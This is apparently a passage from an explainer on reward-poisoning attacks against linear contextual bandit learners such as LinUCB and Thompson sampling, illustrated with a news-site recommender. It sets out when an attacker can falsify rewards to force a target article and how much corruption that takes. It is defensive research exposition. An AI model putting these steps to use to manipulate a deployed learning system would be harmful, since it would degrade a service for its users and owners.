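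If some θ matches the target arm's true reward and makes the target the best arm, the attacker can make the other arms' rewards look as if θ were the truth. A low-regret learner then pulls the target in nearly every round. If no such θ exists, the attack fails. A learner that pulls the target that often learns its true reward, because the attacker would have to falsify too many rewards to hide it, and no estimate that agrees with this reward makes the target the best arm.

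Their proof that some learner resists the attack uses LinUCB rather than Thompson sampling, but in the example linear Thompson sampling is also protected. If the value drawn for reporting is positive, one of the other two articles always beats the neutral one. The learner can therefore choose the neutral article only when that value is negative, and to keep the learner choosing it, the attacker would have to falsify rewards in proportion to T.

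But the condition protects the site against only one choice of target, and an attacker who only wants to do damage can pick another that works. The attacker could promote the left-leaning article instead, with θ = (−0.5, 0.25). That article keeps its true reward of 1, while the neutral one appears to give 0.25 and the right-leaning one 0. The site then loses two minutes of reading per visitor, as much as it would have lost with the neutral article.

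Full protection requires that no worse arm meets the condition, which is possible when there are few features. If there is only one feature, and two articles have values of 1 and 2 with μ = 1, every honest reward from the worse article is also evidence for the better one. With unrelated arms, every target meets the condition because each arm has a feature of its own. The same is true in the model of Garcelon and colleagues, where each arm has its own parameter vector. Protection is therefore possible for a site that fits one common model, but not for one that fits a separate model to each article. Later work covers the same question for more complicated problems. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), for instance, studies linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situations that follow.

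Even where an attack is possible, an attacker who doesn't know μ may have to change the rewards by much more in total than with unrelated arms. Wang, Xu and Wang's attack first falsifies the rewards of all arms, so that the learner pulls the target and the attacker can estimate its true reward. It then checks the condition and continues only if some θ works. Against LinUCB, the total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, or about 32,000 for a million rounds if we also ignore constants. Against a robust elimination algorithm, it is of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000. Nobody has shown that these totals are the smallest possible, and Wang, Xu and Wang leave that question open.

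In tests of the attack on 30 arms with ten features over 10,000 rounds, both learners ended up pulling the target most of the time. The random problems were redrawn until the condition held, so the results don't show how often shared features would protect a real site.
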